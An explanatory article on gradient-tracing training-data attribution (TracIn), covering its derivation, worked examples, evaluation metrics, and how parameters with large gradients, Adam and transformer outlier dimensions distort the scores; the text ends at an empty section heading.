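# Why gradient tracing over-credits parameters with large gradients and gives noisy scores: failure modes and corrections in training-data attribution

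## What gradient tracing computes

Training-data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a given output of a machine-learning model. For instance, when a language model gets the date of a battle wrong, researchers can use attribution to look for the documents behind the mistake. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models, also mentions using attribution to detect test material that leaked into the training set.

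Gradient tracing is a method for attributing a model's prediction on one example, the query, to its training data. It scores each training example by comparing its gradient with the query's at several points during training. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced the best-known version, TracIn. TracIn is easy to implement, but its formula lets parameters with large gradients dominate the score and makes the score shift with the order of the training data and the random seed.

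### Loss, gradient and training step

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which we write as a list $w$. The loss $\ell(w, z)$ is a number that measures how badly the network with parameters $w$ predicts example $z$. The gradient $\nabla \ell(w, z)$ lists, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Changing every parameter slightly in the direction opposite to the sign of its entry therefore lowers the loss on $z$.

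Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does this over and over. At step $t$ it takes a training example $z_t$ and updates the parameters:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta_t \nabla \ell(w_t, z_t)$$

The step size $\eta_t$, or learning rate, is a small positive number. In practice, each step moves the parameters against the average gradient of a minibatch, a group of examples that may number in the hundreds or thousands. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch. Engineers usually save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints, during training.

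### From loss drops to dot products

Suppose for the moment that every step uses a single training example. Then there is a natural way to hand out credit: measure the query's loss before and after each step, and assign the change to whichever example produced the step. Pruthi and colleagues define the idealized score of a training example $z$ for a query $z'$ as the total over all the steps that used $z$:

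$$\text{TracInIdeal}(z, z') = \sum_{t:\, z_t = z} \big[\ell(w_t, z') - \ell(w_{t+1}, z')\big]$$

A training example with a positive score lowered the query's loss and is called a proponent, while one with a negative score raised it and is called an opponent.

The definition has a convenient bookkeeping property. Add up the scores of all $n$ training examples and the result is exactly the query's total loss reduction over a run of $T$ steps:

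$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{TracInIdeal}(z_i, z') = \ell(w_0, z') - \ell(w_T, z')$$

The lemma holds because each step uses exactly one example, so summing over examples is the same as summing over steps. In that sum, the loss after each step cancels against the loss before the next, leaving only the starting loss and the final loss. This guarantees that the scores add up to the right total, but not that the total is split correctly among examples. An example gets all the credit for its own step, even if the step helped only because of what the network had already learned from earlier examples.

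As a practical method the idealized score is hopeless, since somebody would have to know the query before training began and measure its loss at every step. TracIn gets around this with a first-order Taylor approximation, which treats the loss as a straight line over the short distance of one step. Write $g_t(z)$ for the gradient of example $z$'s loss at the parameters $w_t$. Then

$$\ell(w_{t+1}, z') - \ell(w_t, z') \approx g_t(z') \cdot (w_{t+1} - w_t)$$

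The error is of the order of the squared step length. Under SGD the change in parameters is just $-\eta_t \, g_t(z_t)$, and substituting it gives

$$\text{drop in the query's loss at step } t \;\approx\; \eta_t \, g_t(z_t) \cdot g_t(z')$$

The right-hand side is a dot product: multiply the two gradients entry by entry, then add up the products. Where the two entries for a parameter have the same sign, the training step moved that parameter in a direction that also helps the query. TracIn adds these terms over all the steps that used $z$:

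$$\text{TracIn}(z, z') = \sum_{t:\, z_t = z} \eta_t \, g_t(z) \cdot g_t(z')$$

### One step with actual numbers

For example, a model with two parameters, $a$ and $b$, predicts $a x_1 + b x_2$ from two inputs. The loss is half the squared error, and the parameters start at $a = 1$, $b = 0$. The gradient is the error (prediction minus target) times the inputs.

The training example has inputs $(1, 2)$ and target 3. The model predicts 1, so the error is $-2$ and the gradient is $(-2, -4)$. The query has inputs $(3, 1)$ and target 5. The model predicts 3, so the error is again $-2$, the loss is 2, and the gradient is $(-6, -2)$.

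The dot product is $(-2)(-6) + (-4)(-2) = 12 + 8 = 20$. With a step size of 0.01, TracIn predicts that the query's loss will fall by 0.2. Taking the step changes the parameters to $a = 1.02$ and $b = 0.04$, which raises the prediction for the query to 3.10 and lowers its loss from 2 to 1.805. The true reduction is 0.195, so the approximation is off by 0.005.

The prediction is less accurate for a larger step. With a step size of 0.1, the predicted reduction is 2, the whole of the loss, while the true reduction is 1.5. Making the step ten times larger increases the error a hundredfold, from 0.005 to 0.5, as expected when the error is of the order of the squared step length.

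### Minibatches and checkpoints

With minibatches the idealized definition breaks down, because a single change in loss now has many causes. One could give every member of the batch an equal share. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, point out the trouble with that: it cannot separate the examples that helped from those that hurt. The Taylor approximation avoids the difficulty. The batch gradient is an average of $b$ individual gradients (here $b$ is the batch size), so the predicted loss change is a sum of $b$ separate terms, and each example can take its own:

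$$\text{TracIn}(z, z') = \sum_{t:\, z \in B_t} \frac{1}{b} \, \eta_t \, g_t(z) \cdot g_t(z')$$

where $B_t$ is the minibatch at step $t$. Put a companion into the batch of the worked example, with inputs $(1, 0)$ and target 0. Its gradient is $(1, 0)$ and its dot product with the query's gradient is $-6$. At a step size of 0.01 the original example now gets $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.01 \times 20 = 0.1$ and the companion gets $-0.03$. Their sum, 0.07, is close to the true reduction of 0.0694. An equal split would have credited both with about 0.035 and turned an opponent into a proponent.

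One obstacle remains. The formula needs the parameters at every step at which $z$ appeared, so computing it means replaying the entire run. Pruthi and colleagues therefore fall back on checkpoints. They assume that each training example comes up exactly once between one checkpoint and the next and that the step size stays constant in between, and they let the gradient at the next checkpoint stand in for the gradient at the moment of use. With $k$ checkpoints $w_{t_1}, \dots, w_{t_k}$ the score becomes

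$$\text{TracInCP}(z, z') = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i \, g_{t_i}(z) \cdot g_{t_i}(z')$$

This is the formula most people mean by gradient tracing. Omitting the factor $1/b$ doesn't change the ranking if the batch size is constant, because the factor would scale every score equally.

TracIn uses a record of which training example was used at each step. TracInCP instead evaluates every training example at every checkpoint, whether or not the example was used recently, so two identical copies always get the same score. Pruthi and colleagues also interpret the TracInCP formula as approximating the effect an example would have had if training had visited it at each checkpoint. Under this interpretation, one can even score an example that was never in the training set, because the score estimates the effect of hypothetical training steps. The lemma about total loss reduction then holds only approximately,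 and only if training used each example once per checkpoint.

### TracIn's own tests

Pruthi and colleagues tested the Taylor approximation on the MNIST handwritten digits, using a network with three hidden layers and 240,000 parameters. For every training step and each of 100 randomly chosen test images, they compared the loss change the formula predicted for the whole minibatch with the actual change. The correlation was 0.978, so the linear approximation was good at the step sizes of that run. But because they compared totals for whole minibatches, the formula could still divide credit poorly among the examples within each one. They also compared only one step at a time, so the result doesn't show how later training changes an example's contribution.

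In their other main test, they checked whether the scores could find mislabelled training data. They used a 56-layer image network and CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. They replaced the correct labels of 10% of the training images with the wrong label that a previously trained model rated most likely for each image. Training on the corrupted set cut test accuracy from 93.4% to 87.0%. They then computed each training image's self-influence, which is its score with itself as the query, and sorted the images from highest to lowest. A mislabelled image should rank near the top because it is an outlier that the network can fit only by learning something specific to it.

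The first 20% of the TracInCP ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images. Influence functions and representer points, another earlier method, found fewer than half in the first 20% of their rankings. The comparison used only the network's last layer because the full calculation for influence functions took too much computation. TracInCP used every thirtieth checkpoint of a 270-epoch run. With one checkpoint per epoch, the network trained on each image thirty times between the checkpoints used, although the derivation allows for only one. Giving all checkpoints equal weight, and so ignoring the learning rate, produced similar results. The thirtieth checkpoint found more mislabelled deer and frogs, while the 150th found more mislabelled trucks.

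This test is weaker evidence for attribution than it appears. When the training example and the query are the same, the dot product is the squared length of a single gradient, so sorting by self-influence means sorting by squared gradient length, summed over checkpoints. That is a sensible way to find bad labels, but it doesn't test whether the method can do what attribution is supposed to do, which is identify which of many other examples shaped a given prediction.

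### Adam and the influence function

The derivation of TracIn uses the SGD update to replace the change in parameters with a multiple of the training gradient. Pruthi and colleagues wrote that the formula should change if another optimizer, such as Adam, performs the updates, but they expected the practical checkpoint form to stay the same. They also applied TracIn to a house-price model that they had trained with Adam. Hammoudeh and Lowd likewise hold that the step-by-step formula would need to change significantly to match such an optimizer. The choice of optimizer matters more now because almost all modern models are trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam that also shrinks the weights at each step (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026, *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*).

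Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, keep two running averages for every parameter, $m$ for the gradient and $v$ for the squared gradient, and divide one by the square root of the other. With $g_t$ as the minibatch gradient and every operation applying to each parameter separately, the rule is

$$m_t = m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\big(g_t - m_{t-1}\big), \qquad v_t = v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\big(g_t^2 - v_{t-1}\big)$$

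$$w_t = w_{t-1} - \alpha \, \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon}, \qquad \hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}, \quad \hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t}$$

The hats mark averages that have been corrected for starting at zero. By default $\beta_1$ is 0.9 and $\beta_2$ is 0.999, so the average of squared gradients gives much more weight to older steps than the average of gradients does. The default step size $\alpha$ is 0.001, and $\epsilon$, which keeps the denominator from reaching zero, is $10^{-8}$. If all of a parameter's gradients were a hundred times larger, the factor would cancel and the step would stay the same, apart from the tiny effect of $\epsilon$. In the worked example, SGD moved $b$ twice as far as $a$ because $b$'s gradient was twice as large, whereas Adam's first step would move both by the same distance.

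The main alternative to gradient tracing is the influence function, which Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted from robust statistics. It works from the final parameters $w$ alone and predicts that removing $z$ from a training set of $n$ examples would raise the query's loss by

$$\frac{1}{n} \, \nabla \ell(w, z')^{\top} H^{-1} \, \nabla \ell(w, z)$$

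Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. It describes the curvature of the loss, with each entry giving how fast the gradient for one parameter changes as another parameter moves. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to directions in which the loss curves sharply, where the rest of the data strongly constrains the parameters, and more weight to flat directions. The derivation requires the loss to be strictly convex (bowl-shaped) and the model to be at its minimum, and neither condition holds for a typical neural network. The Hessian is also very large. For the 240,000-parameter MNIST network, it would have nearly 58 billion entries. TracIn omits the Hessian, so it compares the two gradients without accounting for curvature.

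### How researchers grade the scores

Nobody can look up the true contribution of a training example, and researchers have settled on several substitutes that measure different things.

The leave-one-out effect is the oldest. Train the model, remove one example, train again, and record how much the query's loss went up:

$$\text{LOO}(z, z') = \ell(w_T^{-z}, z') - \ell(w_T, z')$$

where $w_T^{-z}$ are the final parameters without $z$. On a simple classifier for MNIST, Koh and Liang found that influence functions matched this quantity closely. For large networks it is expensive, at one training run per example, and so noisy that, as *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) found for a small network, the effect shows up only in averages over a very large number of runs. Pruthi and colleagues object to it on principle as well. If the training set contains two copies of an example, deleting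 one may change nothing, although the pair together mattered a great deal. TracIn was never an estimate of the leave-one-out effect, so a gap between them is not by itself an error in TracIn. Still, a user who wants to know what would happen without a document is asking the leave-one-out question.

A narrower version stays within one training run. It removes $z$ from the minibatch at step $t$ of a recorded run, then replays the later steps with the same batches in the same order. The resulting change in the query's final loss is the single-run leave-one-out effect. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this as trajectory-specific leave-one-out and credits the idea to earlier work by Hara and colleagues. Keeping the initialization and data order fixed removes most of the randomness. For a run that consists of one step on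 one example, the effect equals TracIn's idealized score, which is 0.195 in the worked example. In longer runs the two differ, because the idealized score measures the change in loss right after the step, while the single-run effect includes whatever later steps do to that change. The same example can also have a large single-run effect at one point in training and a small one at another.

Park and colleagues moved from single examples to large groups when they introduced the linear datamodeling score in *TRAK* (2023). *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) gives the recipe:

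1. Draw many random subsets of the training set, all of the same size.
2. Train several models on each subset with different random seeds, and average their outputs on the query.
3. For each subset, add up the attribution scores of the examples in it. This sum is the method's prediction.
4. Rank the subsets by prediction and by actual output, compute the correlation between the two rankings (Spearman correlation), and average over many queries.

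A value of 1 means that the summed scores rank the subsets correctly, and 0 means that their ranking is unrelated to the correct one. A hundred subsets with five seeds each require 500 training runs. Using fewer seeds lowers the value. In *TRAK*, values were lower with one model per subset than with an average over five. Values from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless the number of seeds matches. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) derives corrections for noise from the choice of seeds.

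The linear datamodeling score depends only on ranks, so doubling every attribution score leaves it unchanged, and a method can do well on it while getting the size of every effect wrong. The metric also treats a subset's effect as the sum of its examples' individual contributions. In *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026), a predictor's direct forecasts for whole subsets had a rank correlation of 0.738 with the retrained outcomes, while sums of the same predictor's individual scores reached only 0.386.

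Retraining a large language model hundreds of times is infeasible, so researchers often use the tail-patch score instead. They train the finished model for one extra step on an example that the attribution method retrieved, and measure how much the probability of the target text rises. This takes far less compute than retraining, but it measures how much the finished model can still learn from the example, which may be very little if the model learned it thoroughly during training. The score is also somewhat circular as a test of gradient tracing. If the extra step is an SGD step, the Taylor approximation predicts its effect from the dot product of the two gradients at the final checkpoint, which is the last term of TracInCP.

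Mean reciprocal rank applies when the experimenter already knows which training example should rank first, for instance the sentence that states the fact being queried. The score for each query is one divided by the rank of the first correct example, and the mean reciprocal rank is the average of these scores. If the correct sentence ranks first for one query, fourth for another and twentieth for a third, the scores are 1, 0.25 and 0.05, and their mean is 0.43. A plain text search can do very well on this measure by finding sentences that state the fact, even if the model learned it from other examples.

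## How parameters with large gradients dominate the score

At a single checkpoint, and leaving out the learning rate, the TracIn score of a training example $z$ for a query $z'$ is a sum with one term for each of the model's $p$ parameters:

$$S(z, z') = \sum_{j=1}^{p} g_j(z)\, g_j(z')$$

Here $g_j(z)$ is the entry for parameter $j$ in the gradient of $z$'s loss. The formula gives every parameter the same weight, but the terms can differ in size by orders of magnitude. The ranking of training examples depends mostly on the terms that vary most from one example to the next.

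### The variance of the score

Draw a training example and a query at random, independently of each other. Suppose that each parameter's gradient averages zero across examples and that the gradients of different parameters are roughly independent. The score then averages zero as well, so its variance is the average of $S^2$. Squaring the sum gives a product for every pair of parameters. Products that involve two different parameters average out to zero, which leaves

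$$\text{Var}(S) = \sum_{j=1}^{p} v_j \, v'_j$$

where $v_j$ is the second moment of parameter $j$, meaning its average squared gradient, over training examples, and $v'_j$ is the same average over queries. The square root of the second moment is the gradient scale, the typical size of that parameter's gradient. If queries resemble training examples, each parameter adds $v_j^2$ to the variance, which is the fourth power of its gradient scale. A parameter with ten times the gradient scale of another therefore adds ten thousand times as much variance.

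Real gradients satisfy neither assumption exactly. When the gradients of different parameters are correlated, the variance also includes their squared covariances, and a direction that combines many parameters can dominate the score just as a single parameter can. If the queries' gradients for parameter $j$ have a nonzero average $\mu_j$, the score contains the term $\mu_j \, g_j(z)$, which doesn't depend on the query and so raises the same training examples in every query's ranking.

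### A model with 1,000 parameters

Suppose a model has 1,000 parameters, ten with a gradient scale of 10 and 990 with a scale of 1. The ten large ones have second moments of 100, so they add $10 \times 100^2 = 100{,}000$ to the score's variance. The other 990 add only 990 in total, so 1% of the parameters account for 99% of the variance.

Another way to describe the imbalance is the effective number of coordinates:

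$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j v_j\right)^2}{\sum_j v_j^2} = \frac{1990^2}{100{,}990} \approx 39$$

Here $n_{\text{eff}}$ is 39, whereas with equal scales it would be 1,000. The value is above ten because the small parameters still account for about half of the gradient's average squared length. Two unrelated gradients typically have a cosine similarity of around $1/\sqrt{n_{\text{eff}}}$, which is 0.16 here and would be 0.03 with equal scales. Dividing each example's whole gradient by its length wouldn't help, since that changes all 1,000 entries by the same factor.

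Whether this does harm depends on which parameters contain information about influence. Suppose a training example did shape the model's prediction on the query, and its gradient correlates with the query's at 0.1 in each of the 990 small-gradient parameters but not at all in the ten large-gradient ones. Its score then exceeds an unrelated example's by $990 \times 0.1 = 99$ on average. The standard deviation of unrelated examples' scores is $\sqrt{100{,}990} \approx 318$, so the signal-to-noise ratio is only about 0.3.

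Dividing each entry of the training and query gradients by its parameter's gradient scale leaves the signal at 99 but lowers the standard deviation to $\sqrt{1000} \approx 32$, which raises the ratio to 3.1. Among a million unrelated examples with normally distributed scores, an influential example with its expected score would rank behind about 380,000 of them before rescaling and about 900 after. This is a large improvement, but the example would still be far outside the top ten results.

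The same correction can also destroy a signal. If the correlation of 0.1 exists only in the ten large parameters, the raw signal is $10 \times 0.1 \times 100 = 100$ and the signal-to-noise ratio is again about 0.3. Rescaling reduces the signal to 1 while the noise is 32, so the ratio falls to 0.03 and the influential example now ranks close to the middle of the corpus.

| Parameters with a correlation of 0.1 | Ratio with raw gradients | Ratio after rescaling |
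|---|---|---|
| The 990 small ones | 0.31 | 3.13 |
| The ten large ones | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| All 1,000 | 0.63 | 3.16 |

*Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (Li, Le et al., 2025) derives the best weights for a model of this kind. It treats each parameter group's contribution to the score as the true influence times a sensitivity $\alpha_j$, plus independent noise with variance $\sigma_j^2$. The weights that maximize the signal-to-noise ratio are proportional to $\alpha_j / \sigma_j^2$. In the example, a parameter's sensitivity is its correlation times its second moment, and its noise variance is the second moment squared, so the best weight is proportional to the correlation divided by the second moment.

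Dividing both gradients by the gradient scale weights each parameter by one over its second moment, which is optimal if all parameters have the same correlation. The plain dot product, which weights all parameters equally, is optimal if the correlation grows in proportion to the second moment, so a parameter with ten times the gradient scale would need a correlation a hundred times as high. That seems unlikely, but equal correlations aren't especially plausible either. When Li and colleagues learned weights for groups of parameters in an ImageNet image classifier, TracIn's linear datamodeling score rose from 11.4% to 23.9%, so equal weights were far from optimal there.

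### Changing a parameter's units

Gradient scales also depend on the arbitrary units in which the programmer expresses each parameter. If the model stores $u_j = w_j / c$ instead of $w_j$, and multiplies it by $c$ whenever it needs $w_j$, it still computes the same function. But a small change in $u_j$ has $c$ times the effect of the same change in $w_j$, so the parameter's entry in both gradients grows by a factor of $c$ and its term in the dot product grows by $c^2$.

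This can reverse a ranking. In the worked example from the previous section, the gradients $(-2, -4)$ and $(-6, -2)$ gave a score of $12 + 8 = 20$. A second training example with inputs $(2, 0)$ and target 4 has gradient $(-4, 0)$ and a score of 24, so it ranks first. If we write the second parameter, $b$, as $10b'$, the first example's score becomes $12 + 800 = 812$, while the second's stays at 24.

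Real networks allow this kind of rescaling without any change to their code. A common type of unit, the ReLU, outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling all the weights into a ReLU and halving all the weights out of it leaves the network's predictions unchanged, but it divides the incoming weights' terms in the dot product by four and multiplies the outgoing weights' terms by four.

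The score of 812 reflects a real effect under SGD, because SGD also depends on the parameter's units. With $b'$ in place of $b$, an SGD step moves the underlying $b$ a hundred times as far, so the first example has more effect on the query. At a step size of 0.0001, the formula predicts that the query's loss will fall by 0.0812, and it actually falls by 0.0804.

Giving $b'$ a learning rate a hundred times smaller would also cancel the change of units. Training would then proceed exactly as before, and the formula would again give the correct score of 20 if it used each parameter's own learning rate. TracIn's formula uses one learning rate for all parameters, which is fine for plain SGD, but Adam in effect sets a separate rate for each parameter.

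### What "bias" means here

Under plain SGD, parameters with large gradients do dominate the immediate change in loss, so the score is right to reflect this. A parameter with ten times the gradient moves ten times as far, and the query's loss is ten times as sensitive to each unit of movement. The dot product correctly multiplies these two factors, which is why Pruthi and colleagues could predict the loss change at each step so accurately on MNIST. If SGD had trained the 1,000-parameter model, the ten large parameters would have produced 99% of the variation in the immediate loss change. The "noise" in that example is noise only if the score is meant to measure something other than that change.

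In attribution, a dot product is biased when it systematically gives parameters different weights from those the user's question calls for. Unlike random error, this bias does not shrink when we average repeated computations, because computing the score again from the same checkpoint gives the same answer.

One such question is what an example did in a run that used Adam. Adam divides each parameter's step by roughly its gradient scale, but it doesn't change how sensitive the query's loss is to that parameter. Ignoring momentum, each parameter's share of the variance in the immediate loss change is then proportional to $v_j$ instead of $v_j^2$. In the 1,000-parameter model, the ten large-gradient parameters would cause about half of that variance (1,000 out of 1,990), but they account for 99% of the variance in the plain dot product.

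Engineers tend to use Adam where gradient scales are most uneven. Tomihari and Sato (2025) studied transformer fine-tuning in *Gradient Heterogeneity Complements Hessian Heterogeneity in Transformer Optimization*. They derived bounds on how many steps training needs, and found that uneven gradients across blocks of parameters slow SGD much more than they slow methods that, like Adam, adjust the step for each parameter. Jin, Liang and Zou (2026), in *Why Adam Can Beat SGD*, also trace Adam's advantage to its division by the second moment. They proved that this division makes runs with unusually poor convergence rarer than under SGD. The dot product is therefore right for an optimizer, SGD, that copes badly with very uneven gradients.

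Deng and colleagues measured how much accuracy is lost when an AdamW run is scored as if SGD had produced it. They computed two scores that follow an example's effect through every later training step, one using SGD's update and the other using AdamW's, and compared each with the single-run leave-one-out effect. For GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text at a learning rate of 0.0001, the rank correlation was 0.37 with the SGD formula and 0.73 with the AdamW formula. For a small convolutional network on MNIST at the same learning rate, the correlations were 0.12 and 0.51. The gap was smallest for a simpler MNIST network at a learning rate of 0.00001, where they were 0.72 and 0.79. Not all of the gap comes from uneven gradient scales, because the AdamW formula also accounts for momentum.

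Raw gradients can also make an important parameter look negligible. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) examined the weights that produce the largest activations in the open language model family Pythia. Weight decay constantly shrinks these weights, so training has to push them back up. Relative to the size of the weights, the push from the raw gradient was about 0.0001, far below the weight-decay coefficient of 0.01. After AdamW's division, the push exceeded the coefficient because a small but persistent gradient also has a small second moment.

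The dot product also poorly predicts the effect of retraining the model without an example. Deng and colleagues start from a formula for the single-run leave-one-out effect that contains a factor $I - \eta_t H_t$ for every later step, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $H_t$ is the Hessian at that step. The dot product omits this factor, which at ordinary step sizes shrinks an example's effect in directions where the loss curves steeply. Tomihari and Sato found that blocks with large gradients often have large curvature too, as expected near a minimum, where the gradient is roughly the curvature times the distance to the minimum. The dot product therefore tends to give the most weight to changes that later training partly undoes, under SGD as well.

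### Where uneven gradient scales come from

A weight in a neural network multiplies an input, and its gradient is that input times the error signal at the weight's output. If one input is typically a hundred times larger than the others, the weights that multiply it tend to have gradients a hundred times larger, and their terms in the dot product are typically ten thousand times larger.

Transformers have inputs like this. At each layer, a transformer represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers called the hidden state. *BERT Busters* (2021) identified a few positions in this list, called outlier dimensions, whose scaling factors and biases are unusually large throughout the network. It found them in six BERT-family models and four other transformers, including GPT-2.

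Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured how far such dimensions dominate comparisons between hidden states. They took random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia and split the cosine similarity of each pair into one term per dimension, just as the formula for $S$ splits the score into one term per parameter. In two layers of XLNet, a single dimension out of 768 accounted for more than 99% of the average similarity. This may not affect a ranking, because a dimension with the same large value for every token just adds a constant. So they removed the largest dimension and checked how well the similarities computed without it matched the originals. In the eleventh layer of BERT, the remaining 767 dimensions explained less than 5% of the variance in the original similarities. For Word2Vec, an older word-embedding model that isn't a transformer, the figure was 99.8%.

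These are comparisons of hidden states, and gradient tracing compares gradients, but at the output layer there is a direct connection. As Ran, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution*, show, the output layer's gradient at one token position is the outer product of the prediction error $r$ and the final hidden state $h$. The dot product of two such gradients is therefore

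$$(r \cdot r')\,(h \cdot h')$$

If one dimension contributes 99% of $h \cdot h'$, the weights attached to it contribute 99% of the gradient dot product. The calculation is more complicated for whole documents, because each gradient sums over many positions. Layers inside the network also normalize the hidden state before using it, and the learned scaling factors in that step can shrink an outlier dimension.

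Discarding outlier dimensions can damage a model. In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) set 48 of BERT's 110 million parameters to zero, the ones behind two outlier dimensions, and accuracy on a test of logical inference between sentences fell from 84.5% to 58.4%. Removing two random dimensions had no effect. Timkey and van Schijndel zeroed dimensions one layer at a time and found that the ones that dominate similarity don't dominate the model's predictions to the same degree. These results are compatible, since a dimension can be essential to the model and still have far too much weight in a comparison.

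Puccetti and colleagues found that the size of BERT's outlier activations correlates with how often a token occurs in the training data, and Timkey and van Schijndel found that outlier dimensions correlate strongly with punctuation and with a token's position in the text. An attribution score that relied mainly on these dimensions could therefore rank documents with similar formatting above documents about the same subject. This is an inference from activations, since neither paper tested attribution scores.

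Adam appears to be one cause of the outliers. McClendon and colleagues cite Elhage and colleagues, who attributed the outliers' alignment with individual dimensions to Adam's separate scaling of each dimension and ruled out layer normalization and rounding errors as the reason. They also cite a team that trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens with a different optimizer and didn't get the usual outliers. If this is right, Adam helps create the imbalance that makes a score derived from SGD misleading.

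Attention is another source of uneven gradients. In each attention head, a token takes a weighted average of information from itself and earlier tokens. The weights must sum to one, and many heads put most of the weight on the first token when nothing else is relevant. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026) point out in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* that error signals flow back along the same weights, so the first token collects signals from all the later tokens that attended to it. In models including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, the gradient at the first token was typically 10 to 100 times the average for the next 31 tokens.

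*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that the most extreme activations also tend to occur at the first token, in fixed dimensions that are largely independent of the input. After normalization, such a hidden state has nearly all its magnitude in one or a few dimensions. A weight's gradient is the product of the activation and the error signal, so the first token should contribute very large gradients to much the same small set of weights whatever the document is about. However, Chen and colleagues measured gradients with respect to activations and did not check this for the weights.

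Newer architectures reduce some of these extremes without evening out the dimensions. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) found that GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, has neither attention sinks on real tokens nor massive activations, but still has fixed dimensions with persistently large values. Tomihari and Sato found that gradients are more uneven in transformers that apply layer normalization after adding a layer's output to the hidden state than in those that apply it beforehand.

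Excluding a fixed list of dimensions for each architecture would not work either, because the largest dimensions can change with the random seed. McClendon and colleagues compared three Pythia models with 410 million parameters that differed only in their seed, and no two models shared any of their three largest dimensions. Within a run, however, the largest dimensions settled early, at around step 4,000 of 143,000 in the model the researchers followed. Averaging over more checkpoints from the same run is therefore unlikely to stop these dimensions from dominating the score.

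Gradient size also differs between whole layers. Ran and colleagues found that the output layer of OLMo-32B, an open language model, had 27.8 times the squared gradient length of the average transformer layer. If both spread their gradients over the same effective number of coordinates, the output layer would add about 770 times as much variance to the score. They also caution that a large gradient doesn't guarantee useful retrieval.

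The arithmetic is clear, but it is less clear how much large gradient components hurt attribution in a large language model. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) cite the work on outlier dimensions as a reason to rescale gradients, but say only that large components "might dominate" the dot product. They used gradients from a model with 8 billion parameters to search 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences for those that state a given fact. With each example's gradient already scaled to the same length, dividing by the square root of the second moment raised the mean reciprocal rank from 0.266 to 0.300. This gain is much smaller than the tenfold improvement in the 1,000-parameter example, where all of the signal was in the parameters with small gradients.

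## Which layers carry the signal

Storing the full gradient of every training example takes too much memory for a large model, so researchers often compute attribution scores from a single layer, which gives every other layer a weight of zero. They usually chose the last layer until *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (Yeh et al., 2022) argued that the first layer works much better for language models.

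### The cancellation effect

Training examples often pull a parameter in opposite directions. The parameter then barely moves, but each example still has a large gradient there, which adds a large term to its score. Yeh and colleagues call this the cancellation effect. They argue that it inflates the scores of most training examples and so makes the influential ones harder to pick out. To measure it for a set of weights $W$, they use the ratio

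$$C(W) = \frac{\sum_c \eta_c \sum_i \lVert \nabla_W \ell(w_c, z_i) \rVert}{\sum_c \lVert W_{c+1} - W_c \rVert}$$

where $c$ runs over the checkpoints and $i$ over the training examples. The numerator adds up the lengths of all the examples' gradients, multiplied by the learning rate. The denominator is the distance the weights actually moved.

Bias terms have especially high ratios. A bias is a constant that a unit adds to its output whatever the input. A weight's gradient is zero for any example whose input to that weight is zero, which happens often after a ReLU. A bias isn't multiplied by an input, so almost every example gives it a nonzero gradient.

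Yeh and colleagues measured this in a small convolutional network that sorts news articles into four topics. Excluding word embeddings, the network had 21,222 parameters, of which 102 were biases. The summed gradient lengths were slightly larger for the biases than for all the weights together, but the biases moved only about a sixth as far, so their cancellation ratio was 6.6 times as high. This is a real case of the imbalance described in the previous section, where 0.5% of these parameters can dominate the score.

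To see whether this harmed the scores, they used a deletion test. For each query, they removed the top proponents from the training set, retrained the network, and measured how much its output for the query's correct class fell. They did the same for the top opponents, whose removal should raise that output. Leaving the biases out of the score increased the average fall from 0.036 to 0.065 and the average rise from 0.011 to 0.046.

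Yeh and colleagues expected later layers to suffer more from cancellation than early ones, because later layers compute features that many examples share. The average cosine similarity between two examples' gradients did rise with depth, from 0.035 in the first layer to 0.23 in the last. They then repeated the deletion test with scores from one layer at a time, without biases:

| Layer used for the score | Cancellation ratio | Change after removing proponents | Change after removing opponents |
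|---|---|---|---|
| First (word embeddings) | 1,863 | −0.077 | +0.045 |
| Second | 2,019 | −0.075 | +0.022 |
| Third | 3,126 | +0.012 | +0.006 |
| Last | 2,966 | −0.016 | −0.032 |
| All | 2,368 | −0.065 | +0.046 |

Removing the examples that scored as opponents in the last layer made the prediction worse instead of better. Scores from the first layer alone worked about as well as scores from all the layers together.

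However, high cancellation doesn't prove that a parameter is irrelevant. Suppose a model predicts $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + b$, with all three parameters starting at zero. Example A has inputs $(1, 0)$ and target 1, and example B has inputs $(0, 1)$ and target −1. If every training step uses both examples, their gradients for $b$ cancel exactly, so $b$ never moves and its cancellation ratio is infinite. If we remove A and retrain, $b$ and $w_2$ change equally to fit B, and both end up at −0.5. When a query's inputs are both zero, the prediction is just $b$, so removing A changes it from 0 to −0.5 entirely through the parameter with infinite cancellation.

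### Scores from word embeddings

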